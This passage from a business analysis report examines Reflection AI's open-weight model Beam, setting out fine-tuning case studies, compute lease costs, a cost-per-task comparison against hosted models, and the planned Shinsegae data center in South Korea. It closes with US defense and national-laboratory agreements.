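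The margin depended on skilled training. A standard reinforcement learning recipe reached only 73.5%. Bridgewater's main improvements were to alternate between tasks from batch to batch, change the formula for updating the model, and penalize the model for drifting too far from an earlier good version. With any one of these changes removed, the model scored between 72% and 75%, below the best closed model. An institution with good data and an ordinary training team might have concluded that tuning didn't work.

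The Decoder notes that these figures come from an internal evaluation. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since Thinking Machines sells Tinker and Bridgewater is a paying customer, according to Fortune (2026).

The database study started with Kimi-K2.6, another Chinese open model. After tuning, it scored 91.37% at 3.5 cents per question, while leading closed models scored in the mid-80s. When it answered each question 16 times and took the most common result, it reached 92.97%, just above the human benchmark of 92.96%. The training and test questions came from the same family of public data, which probably helped. The researchers also tried two unrelated tests with a tuned Qwen model, but compared it only with the same model trained on uncorrected data. Those results show that cleaning the data helps on other tasks, but not whether a tuned model would beat closed ones on them.

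The third case is much broader and less favorable. Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, retrained all the parameters of Qwen3.5-397B for work in law, tax and journalism. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, compared the result with its starting point and with models that had no such training:

| Average score | Qwen3.5 before tuning | Thomson, tuned | GLM-5.2, untuned | Kimi K3, untuned | Claude Opus 4.8, closed |
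|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 82.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 66.8 | 57.4 |

Tuning improved the model in all three target fields and brought it level with Opus 4.8 in law. But Kimi K3 did better in tax and journalism without this training, and GLM-5.2 came within half a point in law and tax. The tuned model also got worse at coding, which Thomson Reuters had not targeted. A smaller tuned model improved on legal work overall but scored 79.9 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, compared with 80.3 before tuning and 83.1 for Google's untuned Gemma 4. The drop from 80.3 may be noise, but the gap with Gemma is less likely to be.

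The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole program, including staff, experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million, though much of that paid for research and software that Thomson Reuters can reuse. An institution that only wanted higher scores might have done better to wait for the next free model. Thomson Reuters did get a model that it can keep improving and that is cheaper to run than Kimi K3, with 17 billion active parameters compared with Kimi K3's 104 billion.

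Private documents may have given Thomson Reuters a clearer advantage than tuning did. In a blind comparison, experts preferred its system to five OpenAI and Anthropic models in 54% to 64% of legal conversations. Its system could search the company's legal databases, while the other models had the open web. The result reflects the documents as well as the model, which is a reason to try retrieval before tuning.

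Olson's claim therefore holds up best for narrow, frequent tasks where experts can supply reliable labels or a program can check the answer, such as the insurer's claim sorting. Even for these tasks, the advantage may not last, because closed models keep improving too. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model named in Bridgewater's June study, already had a successor.

### Why hedge funds are interested

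Olson reported interest among hedge funds and trading firms, and Bridgewater is a public example. Its researchers argue that when every investor can read the same public information, an advantage has to come from judgment. A closed model sold to all of a fund's competitors is unlikely to provide an advantage, and a fund that sent its own judgments to an outside company would risk leaking them.

The firms with the most resources will probably gain the most. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* argues that data, infrastructure and capital still decide which funds succeed. The expert labels that made Bridgewater's model work are expensive for a small firm to produce.

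Reflection can't assume that these buyers will insist on an American model. Bridgewater used Chinese open models in both of its studies, and Thomson Reuters used them in a project it describes as sovereign AI. Beam may have to win such customers on cost and quality. Bridgewater measured how accurately its tuned model sorts documents and answers database questions, but published nothing on whether its investments performed better as a result.

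## Who supplies the computing power, and when does owning a system pay?

Reflection rents chips from SpaceX and Nebius to train its own models, and it has not announced any computing capacity for customers. An institution that wants its own system has to find its own chips or negotiate for them. At late-2026 prices, a private Beam server can cost less per task than a leading closed API if the server stays busy. It can't match the cheapest hosted open models on cost, so an institution with only occasional work needs another reason to own one.

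### Reflection's two leases

In June 2026 Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis. The payments run for 42 months, from July 1, 2026 through 2029, and total $6.3 billion (The Next Web, *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI*, 2026).

Reflection may never pay that much. Axios reported that either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. If those three months began on July 1, Reflection committed to about six months of rent, or $900 million, and since October it has been able to leave with about $450 million still to pay. SpaceX could also end the contract and rent the chips to a better-paying customer while Reflection was in the middle of training a model.

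The reported terms don't include the number of chips, but another SpaceX contract allows an estimate. Google is paying $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). At the same price per chip, Reflection's $150 million would rent about 18,000, compared with the 10,500 it used for Beam's reinforcement learning. The real number could be lower, because the GB300 is a recent chip and Google's may include older ones.

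The second contract, signed in July, is with Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out AI computing power. It is worth more than $1 billion and also provides GB300 chips through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). Equal installments would be roughly $24 million a month, about a sixth of the SpaceX rent.

Both contracts appear to be for training. Axios described the SpaceX chips as adding to Reflection's computing power for training models, and Antonoglou said the Nebius capacity would let the company "continue to build and train frontier AI models at scale". Reflection could use some of these chips to serve customers, and it needs computing power for its free hosted version of Beam. But the reported terms do not reserve any chips for an institution's AI factory.

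Training also takes ordinary processors, which run the isolated environments where a model practices its tasks. For Beam, Reflection rented these from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, and used 883,006 virtual CPUs (shares of a processor) at the peak, according to Marshall.

The money Reflection is known to have raised won't cover its two leases, which come to about $7.3 billion if they run to the end. In July, The Next Web put the company's total funding at close to $2.6 billion and said it was still in talks to raise another $2.5 billion. FutureSearch dates that round to March. Even with that round, the total would be about $5.1 billion, some of which Reflection has already spent. To keep both leases until 2030, it needs more investment or substantial revenue.

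### Nvidia's roles

Nvidia makes the chips in both leases and holds a stake of about $800 million in Reflection, which rents them. It has also backed Nebius more than once, most recently with $2 billion. So when Reflection pays Nebius, one company Nvidia has funded is paying another to use Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia is also involved in distributing open models. Deutscher reports that Reflection published Beam's weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Constantin. Once the purchase closes, institutions will download Beam from a site owned by Nvidia, which also carries Nvidia's competing Nemotron models.

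Nvidia publicly campaigns for open models. In July it signed an industry letter supporting them, along with Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants regulators to treat open models as an aid to security.

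Nvidia has a commercial interest in institutions owning their systems, and in the AI factory idea that Huang promotes. A shared service can keep its chips busy by serving thousands of customers, while a private server often sits idle at night. If a thousand institutions each bought their own servers, they would need more chips for the same amount of work, which would raise their costs and Nvidia's sales.

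Nvidia's role may grow, as it also discussed supplying Reflection with more chips in their October talks. The option of hiring Reflection's staff could attract regulators. Constantin notes that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid antitrust review. Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer moved to Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesman said the Groq deal showed "the American system working as designed".

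### Is the financing circular?

Critics of such arrangements point out that the money goes in a circle. Nvidia invests in Reflection, Reflection pays SpaceX, and SpaceX buys chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's sales then look like evidence of demand for AI, even though Nvidia supplied part of the money. The companies could also fail together. If Reflection ran out of cash, SpaceX would lose a customer, and Nvidia would lose its investment and perhaps some future orders.

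The usual reply is that this is an ordinary lease. A startup avoids the multibillion-dollar cost of building a data center, and the owner can rent the chips to someone else if the startup leaves. In July, The Next Web reported that demand for computing power was growing faster than new data centers could open. Most of the money also has to come from somewhere other than Nvidia, which counts against the strong version of the objection. Nvidia's $800 million would cover a little over five months of the SpaceX rent, or 11% of the two leases together.

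That answers the criticism that Nvidia is simply buying its own chips. The more serious worry remains that too few institutions will pay Reflection, since the other investors' money isn't revenue either. An institution that plans to depend on Beam's successors is betting that enough others will pay.

### What a task costs

An institution can start with the cost of a single task. As in Marshall's bug-fix example, a model with a higher price per token can cost less per task, but many buyers still look at the price per token. In a VentureBeat survey that Marshall cites, 23% of respondents in September named that price as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August.

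Real bills have two more parts. Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and some attempts fail. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) combines these in a formula, which amounts to:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

PitchBook's typical agent task has 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. The table shows the cost of this task on four hosted models, with prices from Marshall for Muse Spark Open and from Willison for the others. The last column assumes that 95% of the input repeats earlier input, as in Reflection's coding sessions, and applies Google's discount for repeated text.

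| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One attempt | With 95% repeated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | $0.14 | $0.27 | 1.2 cents | – |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | $1.25 | $4.25 | 12.6 cents | – |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (closed) | $1.50 | $7.50 | 18 cents | 9.9 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 | 48 cents | 26 cents |

Even if Gemini 4 Carbon always succeeded, Muse Spark Open would be cheaper per completed task, with no repeated input, as long as it succeeded more than 26% of the time. PitchBook cautions that this kind of calculation makes cheap models look better than they are, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again on the next try.

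Checking for failures also costs money. An employee who costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes checking an answer adds $5, ten times the price of the most expensive attempt in the table. A more reliable model can easily be worth its higher price when people have to check the work. The cheaper model is much more likely to save money if a program can do the checking, as with the insurer's claim sorting once the tests are in place.

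### When a server pays for itself

An institution with its own server pays for time instead of tokens, so the server saves money only if it produces enough tokens. If a server rents for $40 an hour and the alternative is Muse Spark Open at $4.25 per million output tokens, the break-even rate is 9.4 million tokens an hour (40 ÷ 4.25), or about 2,600 a second. Below that rate, the hosted model is cheaper.

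The $40 is an assumption, but Google's contract with SpaceX sets an actual price of $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. That is about $8,360 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour. At that rate, a server with four chips, enough for the compressed versions of Beam, would cost $46 an hour. It would need to write about 3,000 tokens a second to match Muse Spark Open on cost. In Reflection's test, four B300 chips served 64 sessions at about 51 tokens a second each, or roughly 3,260 in total. Beam would just break even if the server ran at 92% of that speed day and night.

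The server breaks even more easily against Gemini 4 Carbon. At $20 per million output tokens, the break-even rate falls to about 640 tokens a second, or 20% of the server's capacity. Until November 30, 2026, Google charged half as much, so the server would have needed to produce twice as many tokens to break even. A buyer of a closed API risks such price increases, whereas an institution with a long lease knows its rent in advance. However, an institution halfway through a three-year lease can't benefit if prices fall.

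These sums count only output, which biases the comparison against owning because hosted services also charge for input. They also leave out staff. The next table therefore gives the full cost of PitchBook's task on a private Beam server. Renting the server at $46 an hour costs about $403,000 a year. Two engineers to run the system, at an assumed $250,000 each including overheads, add $500,000.

| Cost per attempt | Fully busy all year | Fully busy 40 hours a week |
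|---|---|---|
| Rent for one server | 4.7 cents | 20 cents |
| One server and two engineers | 10.5 cents | 44 cents |
| Ten servers sharing two engineers | 5.3 cents | 22 cents |

In Reflection's test, 95% of the input was repeated, so the fair comparison is with the discounted Gemini prices. A single server used only in office hours costs 44 cents a task, compared with 26 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon. Ten servers on the same schedule cost slightly less per task than Carbon. An institution needs ten servers in use around the clock to undercut the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which costs 9.9 cents a task. All of these arrangements cost far more than DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 1.2 cents a task.

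The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens and succeeds equally often. Beam may need fewer tokens than other open models because Reflection trained it to be brief, but it probably succeeds less often than Gemini. All the rent figures would halve if an institution found chips at half Google's price, which is possible, since that price comes from only one contract. The ready-made settings for several serving engines, the software that feeds requests to a model, should save engineers some time at the start, but the institution still needs people to fix the system when it breaks.

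Few institutions will easily keep even one server busy. At full speed, one would finish about 980 of PitchBook's tasks an hour. The insurer with 2,000 claims a day would need it for roughly two hours, or somewhat more, since each claim is a new document. A server rented around the clock would cost 55 cents per claim before staff costs, compared with 48 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon with no repeated input. If the insurer rented the same chips for only two hours each night, the rent would drop to about 5 cents per claim, as long as the claims could wait until evening and the contract allowed medical records on a rented machine. It could also keep the server around the clock and use the idle hours for other work, such as fine-tuning.

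### How Reflection could make money

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone host Beam and sell access to it without paying Reflection. Meta kept more control over Muse Spark Open. A business that hosts it for paying customers must sign an agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million. Reflection has given up income from such agreements, so it has to sell something other than the weights.

Reflection could sell tokens through its own hosted service, which was still in a free beta in mid-October, with no price set. Partners such as Baseten serve the same model, so competition will probably keep margins thin. If hosts charged the same price per active parameter for Beam as for Muse Spark Open, Beam would cost about $2.30 per million output tokens. At the rent assumed above, an institution's own server costs about $3.90 per million even when fully busy. A hosted copy of Beam may well be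 the cheapest option for a buyer willing to share machines.

Customization and support look more promising. In October 2025, TBPN Digest compared Reflection's plan to that of Red Hat, which built a large business on support for free Linux software. Reflection would give away the model and charge for the tools and engineering that make it useful, including tests, fine-tuning and software for running agents. Such work can sell for high prices, as Asimov's did at up to $25,000 per user a year. But the SpaceX lease alone costs $1.8 billion a year, so Reflection would need 72,000 users at Asimov's top price to cover it.

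Contracts for whole facilities could be much larger. The Tech Capital's *Nebius signs $1 billion compute contract with Reflection* reports that Reflection develops infrastructure services for enterprises and public bodies, among other things. The data center planned with Shinsegae would be the first big example. Reflection's income would depend on its role. An adviser earns a fee and risks little, while an owner keeps the rent but must finance the building and the chips.

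Reflection had published no revenue figures by early December 2026, and no customer had announced that it was paying for Beam.

### How much demand is there?

Open models are heavily used on shared platforms but bring in little revenue. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports figures for June 2026 published by Vercel, a web-hosting company that also routes developers' requests to AI models. Open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens but less than 4% of the spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending. Customers therefore paid at least about 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open-weight ones.

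Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, is less encouraging for an American company. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October, Forlini found that the highest-ranked American open model was Nvidia's Nemotron, in sixth place. Developers who can choose freely have mostly chosen Chinese models, and Beam isn't cheap or strong enough to change that by itself, so Reflection's best prospects are buyers who can't use Chinese models.

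Figures for companies are lower but rising. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, found that 6.1% of its customers that spend money on AI paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), which reports the figures, calls this at least a minor shift. By contrast, open models' share of AI workloads fell from 19% to 13% in the six months to mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Mid-Year LLM Report 2025* (2025). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures can't be compared directly with Ramp's because they measure workloads rather than customers.

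One AI investor told Axios that open models will eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries. This is plausible for routine work such as summarizing documents and extracting data, where a company doesn't need the smartest model. But even with 95% of all tokens, open models would account for less than 60% of spending if the price gap on Vercel persisted, and their developers would split that money with the companies that host them.

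All the 2026 figures leave out the customers Reflection wants most, such as a bank that runs an open model on its own chips. Vercel and OpenRouter count only the requests that pass through them, and Ramp counts payments for tokens and subscriptions. Private use could therefore be much larger than the published shares suggest, but Reflection would earn nothing from it unless those customers also paid for help.

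## What have Reflection and Shinsegae agreed to build in South Korea?

Reflection AI and Shinsegae Group have signed a memorandum of understanding for a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea, which would run Reflection's models for Korean companies and public agencies. By early December 2026, almost nine months after signing, they had not announced a joint venture, a site, a power supply, financing or a customer. Shinsegae also plans to use Reflection's technology in its own shops, but neither company has described a working system there.

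### The memorandum

The companies signed an agreement in San Francisco on March 16, 2026. They plan to build a "sovereign AI cloud" in phases, which would run Reflection's open-weight models on Nvidia GPUs, according to their joint press release, *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (Reflection AI, 2026). They also agreed to form a joint venture by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm*.

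Reflection proposed the partnership when Laskin visited Shinsegae's chairman, Chung Yong-jin, in Florida in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center*. According to the same article, Reflection's supply of Nvidia chips made the deal possible. Reflection had not yet released a model when Shinsegae signed, and Beam came out seven months later.

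The press release divides the work as follows:

| What the data center needs | Who is to provide it |
|---|---|
| Land and building | Shinsegae |
| Power and permits | Shinsegae |
| Financing | Shinsegae |
| Nvidia chips | Reflection |
| Models and engineering | Reflection |

The press release doesn't assign daily operation of the data center to either company. *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Reflection will design and operate the equipment inside the building, while Asia Business Daily describes a plan for joint operation. Both could be true if Reflection's engineers run the machines for the joint venture. A Korean ministry using the data center would want to know who operates the machines, because the operator may be able to see what the ministry does with them.

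It is also unclear who pays for the chips, since Reflection is to provide them and Shinsegae the financing. Baxtel, a data center directory, lists a Reflection AI campus in Incheon, west of Seoul, at a cost of $6.8 billion, which neither company has confirmed. The same page reports that LG has committed about $1.35 billion to a 200-megawatt center near Seoul. If LG's figure leaves out the chips, as seems likely, a 250-megawatt building would cost about $1.7 billion at the same rate. The other $5.1 billion of Baxtel's estimate would then be mostly for chips and related equipment. That is about as much as Reflection is known to have raised in total. Reflection could hardly buy the chips on its own, so "provide" probably means that it arranges the supply and the joint venture pays.

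### Why a retailer wants a data center

Shinsegae was part of Samsung until 1991 and is best known for its shops. Its hypermarket company, E-mart, had sales of 28.97 trillion won (about $19 billion) in 2025, down 0.2% from the year before, according to BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* (2026). Operating profit rose almost sevenfold to 322.5 billion won. The Financial News editorial *An AI-Centric Business Overhaul, a Fresh Challenge for Shinsegae* (2026) attributes the data center plan to Shinsegae's judgment that its existing business had reached its limits.

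Shinsegae already has a small AI cloud business. In February 2026 its technology subsidiary, Shinsegae I&C, launched Sparos One, a private cloud service that companies subscribe to for building AI platforms. BizHanKook argues that this makes the data center more feasible. The service gives Shinsegae some engineers and corporate customers, but little preparation for building and filling one of the largest data centers in the country.

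Shinsegae would also be a customer of its own data center. At the signing, Shinsegae described an online shopping agent that would recommend products to each customer and handle payment and delivery. On April 17, 2026, the two companies added a plan to apply AI to retail, covering product sourcing, ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management. E-mart set up a task force, which was to meet Reflection's team in Korea at the end of that month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*.

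The companies haven't explained how any of this would work, but they might, for example, train an agent to order stock. It could use a store's sales and stock records, the weather forecast and the holiday calendar to propose how many boxes of strawberries to buy. A program could score these proposals against E-mart's records of what each store sold and threw away, and Reflection could use the scores for reinforcement learning. But if a store sold out by noon, the records don't show how many more boxes it could have sold, so an agent trained on them would learn to order too few.

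Beam would need a lot of work before E-mart could rely on it. It failed most of the business workflows in Reflection's tests, and little of its training text was in languages other than English. A shopping agent for Korean customers has to understand Korean product names, slang and complaints, so E-mart would have to test Beam on these first.

E-mart is already using AI before the data center opens. Koo Seo-yoon (2026), in *Shin Dong-bin's "AX", Chung Yong-jin's "alliance"*, reports that chatbots quickly resolve more than half of customer complaints at all E-mart and Traders stores, and that self-checkout machines detect items a customer failed to scan. Staff in product development, logistics and finance have their own agents. Koo describes these tools separately from the Reflection partnership, so they are not evidence that E-mart has adopted Reflection's models.

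### The halted talks with OpenAI

In early April 2026, Shinsegae announced a memorandum with OpenAI to develop a ChatGPT-based shopping service that would take E-mart's customers from search through payment to delivery. By April 17, Shinsegae had suspended the talks. An official told Asia Business Daily that the work might overlap with the expanding Reflection partnership, and called the decision a matter of "selection and focus".

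The deal was a success for Reflection. Shinsegae, a large retailer, could have chosen the best-known closed model but gave priority to an open-weight developer with nothing yet on the market. Performance can't have been the reason, since there was no Reflection model to compare. The data center probably mattered more, because it offered Shinsegae a new line of business, while OpenAI's memorandum covered only shopping.

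The episode also shows that a memorandum does little to bind Shinsegae. Its memorandum with OpenAI lasted less than three weeks. The one with Reflection has lasted much longer, but Shinsegae has not committed to Reflection alone. Edaily's *Shinsegae invests in AI company of Amazon founder Bezos* reported on December 4, 2026, that the group had bought a stake in an AI company founded by Jeff Bezos while continuing with the data center.

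### The role of the US government

The Korea Times and Asia Business Daily describe the Shinsegae deal as the first partnership under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department runs the program to promote sales of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centers, models and the services that run on them. A country that buys the whole package has less reason to turn to a Chinese supplier for any part of it.

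Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the signing, called the partnership a "historic milestone" and promised that the US government would actively support it. The State Department added its backing on September 3, when Chung and Laskin attended the Washington launch of a training program for advanced manufacturing. The program is part of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership among allies to secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the deal between Reflection and Shinsegae an important milestone in cooperation between the two countries, according to Lee Kyung-min (2026), in *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington*.

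So far this support has consisted of appearances and statements. The executive order allows federal agencies to support selected export packages with loans and loan guarantees, but neither company has announced any for this project. American backing could still help Shinsegae a lot if Nvidia's chips are scarce or if the US government tightens export rules on them.

The South Korean government's position is less clear. The press release claims that the government supports the project but quotes no Korean official. Asia Business Daily's photograph of the signing shows Lutnick with executives of the two companies. By contrast, the Korean internet company Naver announced a bigger AI factory with Nvidia in July during President Lee Jae-myung's visit to San Francisco for an AI summit. The government may well favor both projects, but it has been more visibly associated with Naver's.

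### How large is 250 megawatts?

Naver's plan gives a rough idea of how many chips the site could hold. NAVER (2026) announced that it would expand its Nvidia-based AI factory in the city of Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts, which it expects to power about 100,000 GPUs. That is about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the power used by the rest of the facility. At the same rate, 250 megawatts would power about 125,000 GPUs.

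The true number could be lower, because developers don't all measure size the same way. BizHanKook cites a data center in Yongin that can draw 100 megawatts from the grid but has only 64 megawatts for its computers. The rest goes to cooling and other equipment. If Shinsegae's figure is for the grid connection and Naver's is for the computers alone, the Shinsegae site would have about 160 megawatts for computing, or 80,000 GPUs by Naver's ratio.

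Either number is far more than a retailer needs. In Reflection's tests, four B300 chips ran the compressed version of Beam for 64 coding sessions at once. At that rate, 125,000 chips could serve two million sessions at once. Even if E-mart's shopping agent became very popular, most of the capacity would have to go to outside customers or to training models.

Shinsegae said in March that the center would be larger than any that existed or was planned in Korea. BizHanKook pointed out at the time that Naver planned to expand its whole Sejong site to 270 megawatts, so the claim was doubtful unless it counted only AI data centers. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center* made a similar claim about a site in Ulsan less than half the size of Shinsegae's.

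| Project | Planned power | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GS Group, Donghae | 1,200 MW | Work began in November 2026 |
| NFD Korea, Dangjin | 300 MW | Construction permits and a power agreement by June 2026 |
| Shinsegae and Reflection | 250 MW | Memorandum signed in March 2026 |
| Naver, Sejong | 200 MW | Expansion of an existing site, announced in July 2026 |
| LG, Paju | 200 MW | LG more than doubled its investment by August 2026 |
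| SK and Amazon Web Services, Ulsan | 100 MW | First 40 MW due in November 2027, the rest by February 2029 |
| KT Cloud, Ansan | 50 MW | Construction began in October 2026, completion due in 2029 |

GS Group's site on the east coast is almost five times the size of Shinsegae's, so the claim that Shinsegae's is Korea's largest is now out of date, though some newspapers still repeated it in November. Lee Hyung-seob (2026), in *Can a "transmission-constrained PPA" solve power supply for the GS AI data center in Donghae?*, identified electricity supply as GS's main difficulty, but GS has a site and has started work there.

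### Where the project stood in December 2026

In September, Shinsegae told Lee Kyung-min that it was still working with Reflection to form the joint venture and choose a site. On November 19, *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No Kyung-min, 2026) still described the data center in the future tense. In the same article, a group official said, "We intend to apply AI to E-mart", which suggests that the retail work had not got far either.

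| Item | Intention | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | Formed by the end of 2026 | Not announced |
| Site | Shinsegae to secure it | Not announced; Baxtel's Incheon listing is unconfirmed |
| Power and permits | Shinsegae to secure them | None announced |
| Financing | Shinsegae to arrange it | None announced |
| Chips | Reflection to supply them from Nvidia | No order announced |
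| Use of Beam | Cloud customers and six areas of retail | No user named |

It is therefore safer to call the Korean project a planned first project than a pilot. A pilot is a small working version that people use and measure, such as an ordering agent in three E-mart stores, and neither company has announced one. The companies may be running trials in private, since they had planned workshops in April and anyone has been able to download Beam since October.

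The two companies could still form the joint venture before the end of the year, since that requires only an agreement between them. The data center will take much longer. Baxtel lists an opening in 2028, with expansions through 2032. That looks optimistic for a project without a confirmed site, unless the first phase is small, because KT Cloud expects its 50-megawatt center, on land it already owns, to take until 2029.

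### Power and permits

A large data center in Korea must pass an assessment of its effect on the electricity grid. In November 2026 the government announced that it would raise the pass mark for data centers in the Seoul region from 70 points to 75, to encourage developers to build elsewhere. The new mark also applies to developers who have applied but not received a result, according to *Higher entry barrier for data centers in the capital region* (Lee Jun-hee, 2026). Incheon is in that region, so Shinsegae would face the higher mark if Baxtel has the right location.

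Other changes would help. Edaily's *AI data center power assessments get an "express train"* (2026) reports that large AI data centers will get a fast track through the power assessment, and that those in special zones will skip its non-technical part. From March 2027, a new law will let developers submit permit applications to the science ministry, which will process them with other agencies within 150 days. In *The public must not bear the cost of grid expansion for AI data centers*, Hwang Se-woong (2026) quotes a ministry official who named four obstacles: power, water, land and the consent of local residents. The law speeds up the paperwork, but Shinsegae would still need a site with enough spare power.

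Spare power is hard to find partly because so many developers have asked for it. Kim Dong-hyo (2026) reports in *"Phantom power" alert for AI data centers and chip complexes* that there are applications for 732 new data centers by 2029, with a combined demand of 49.4 gigawatts, almost 200 times that of Shinsegae's project. An audit of the state electricity company found that 67.7% of the notices it had received about planned power use were not genuine. Shinsegae has to persuade the grid operator that its plan is real, and a signed joint venture with financing would help.

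### Can Shinsegae pay for it?

If Baxtel's figure of $6.8 billion is about right, the project would cost some 10 trillion won, or 32 times E-mart's operating profit in 2025, so Shinsegae will need lenders or other investors. Shinsegae is splitting into two groups, and Chung's, which plans the data center, will be built around E-mart. In the first three quarters of 2026, E-mart had four times the sales of the department store company but only a third of its operating profit, according to Sun Da-hye (2026), in *Chung Yong-jin bets on AI, hotels and Hollywood ahead of group split*.

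The data center also competes for money with Chung's other ventures, which include film and a $500 million partnership to develop luxury hotels. Kim Yong-seok's *Chung Yong-jin's "12 trillion won bet"* (2026) presents these projects together as a test of E-mart's finances. Building in phases reduces the risk because Shinsegae could open a small first section and expand only if customers came.

Shinsegae's data center may not attract enough customers. The Korean government and companies have announced about 20 gigawatts of AI data centers, but only about 12% of that capacity has identified demand, according to an analysis reported by Kim Seung-hwan (2026) in *550 trillion won for AI data centers, but where are the customers?*. Shinsegae is in a somewhat better position than a developer with no use for its own data center, but E-mart could use only a small part of the capacity. Lenders will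 probably want signed contracts from other customers first, and those customers would have to choose Shinsegae over Naver, SK and KT, which have far more experience selling computing services to Korean companies.

### Does an American model count as sovereign?

South Korea is also paying for models of its own. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five Korean teams to develop national foundation models, which they had to train themselves instead of adapting foreign ones. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's cloud company from the program after finding that its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Beam could not qualify under this rule, however much a Korean company fine-tuned it. The chips in the planned data center would also be American.

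Laskin said in the press release that South Korea would be able to "control, audit and evolve" the infrastructure "on its own terms", and Reflection and Shinsegae promise a system "built and operated on home soil". Asia Business Daily similarly argues that open weights let Korean users modify the model and manage their own data, which fits the government's policy on sovereign AI. Elsewhere in the press release, however, the companies promise South Korea only "broad visibility" into the technology.

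The partners' standard may be enough for a hospital that wants to keep patient records in Korea, but it doesn't meet the national program's aim, which is for Korea to be able to produce the next model on its own. If Reflection stopped releasing models, or Nvidia bought it and changed its plans, the Korean data center could keep running the last version it had downloaded, but Korean engineers would have to improve it themselves.

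The joint venture could reduce this dependence by running Korean models on the same chips. Government agencies that insist on a Korean model could then become customers, which would make the data center easier to fill. The companies have announced only Reflection's models so far. Reflection might resist adding others, since it would earn less from a customer who wanted only the chips.

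## What have US government agencies agreed to with Reflection?

Two US departments have agreements with Reflection AI, both announced in May 2026. One agreement would put Reflection's technology on the military's classified networks, and the other would supply open models to 17 national laboratories. Neither department has published a price, an end date or the text of its agreement. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either department was using Beam.

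### The classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection was the smallest of them and had not yet released a model.

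The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are department grades for how sensitive the information on a cloud system may be. Level 6 is for information up to secret and Level 7 is for highly restricted classified data, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, gives secret as the limit for both, but a separate Level 7 would then have little purpose. Oracle's list of the levels it supports, which appears in Edwards (2026), *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, has "Top Secret and Special Access Programs" after Level 6 and doesn't mention Level 7, so Level 7 is probably another name for some of those systems.

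Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an analyst on one can't send requests to an ordinary closed API. The owner of a closed model has to install and run a copy in a data center cleared for classified information. With an open-weight model, the department's own staff or a contractor could transfer the files to the classified network. Beam would fit on a single server, but security officials would have to approve the software and the server first.

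The department also wants to avoid "vendor lock", in which a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that it can't easily leave. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying solely on one model. He argued that it would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the leading model can change from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

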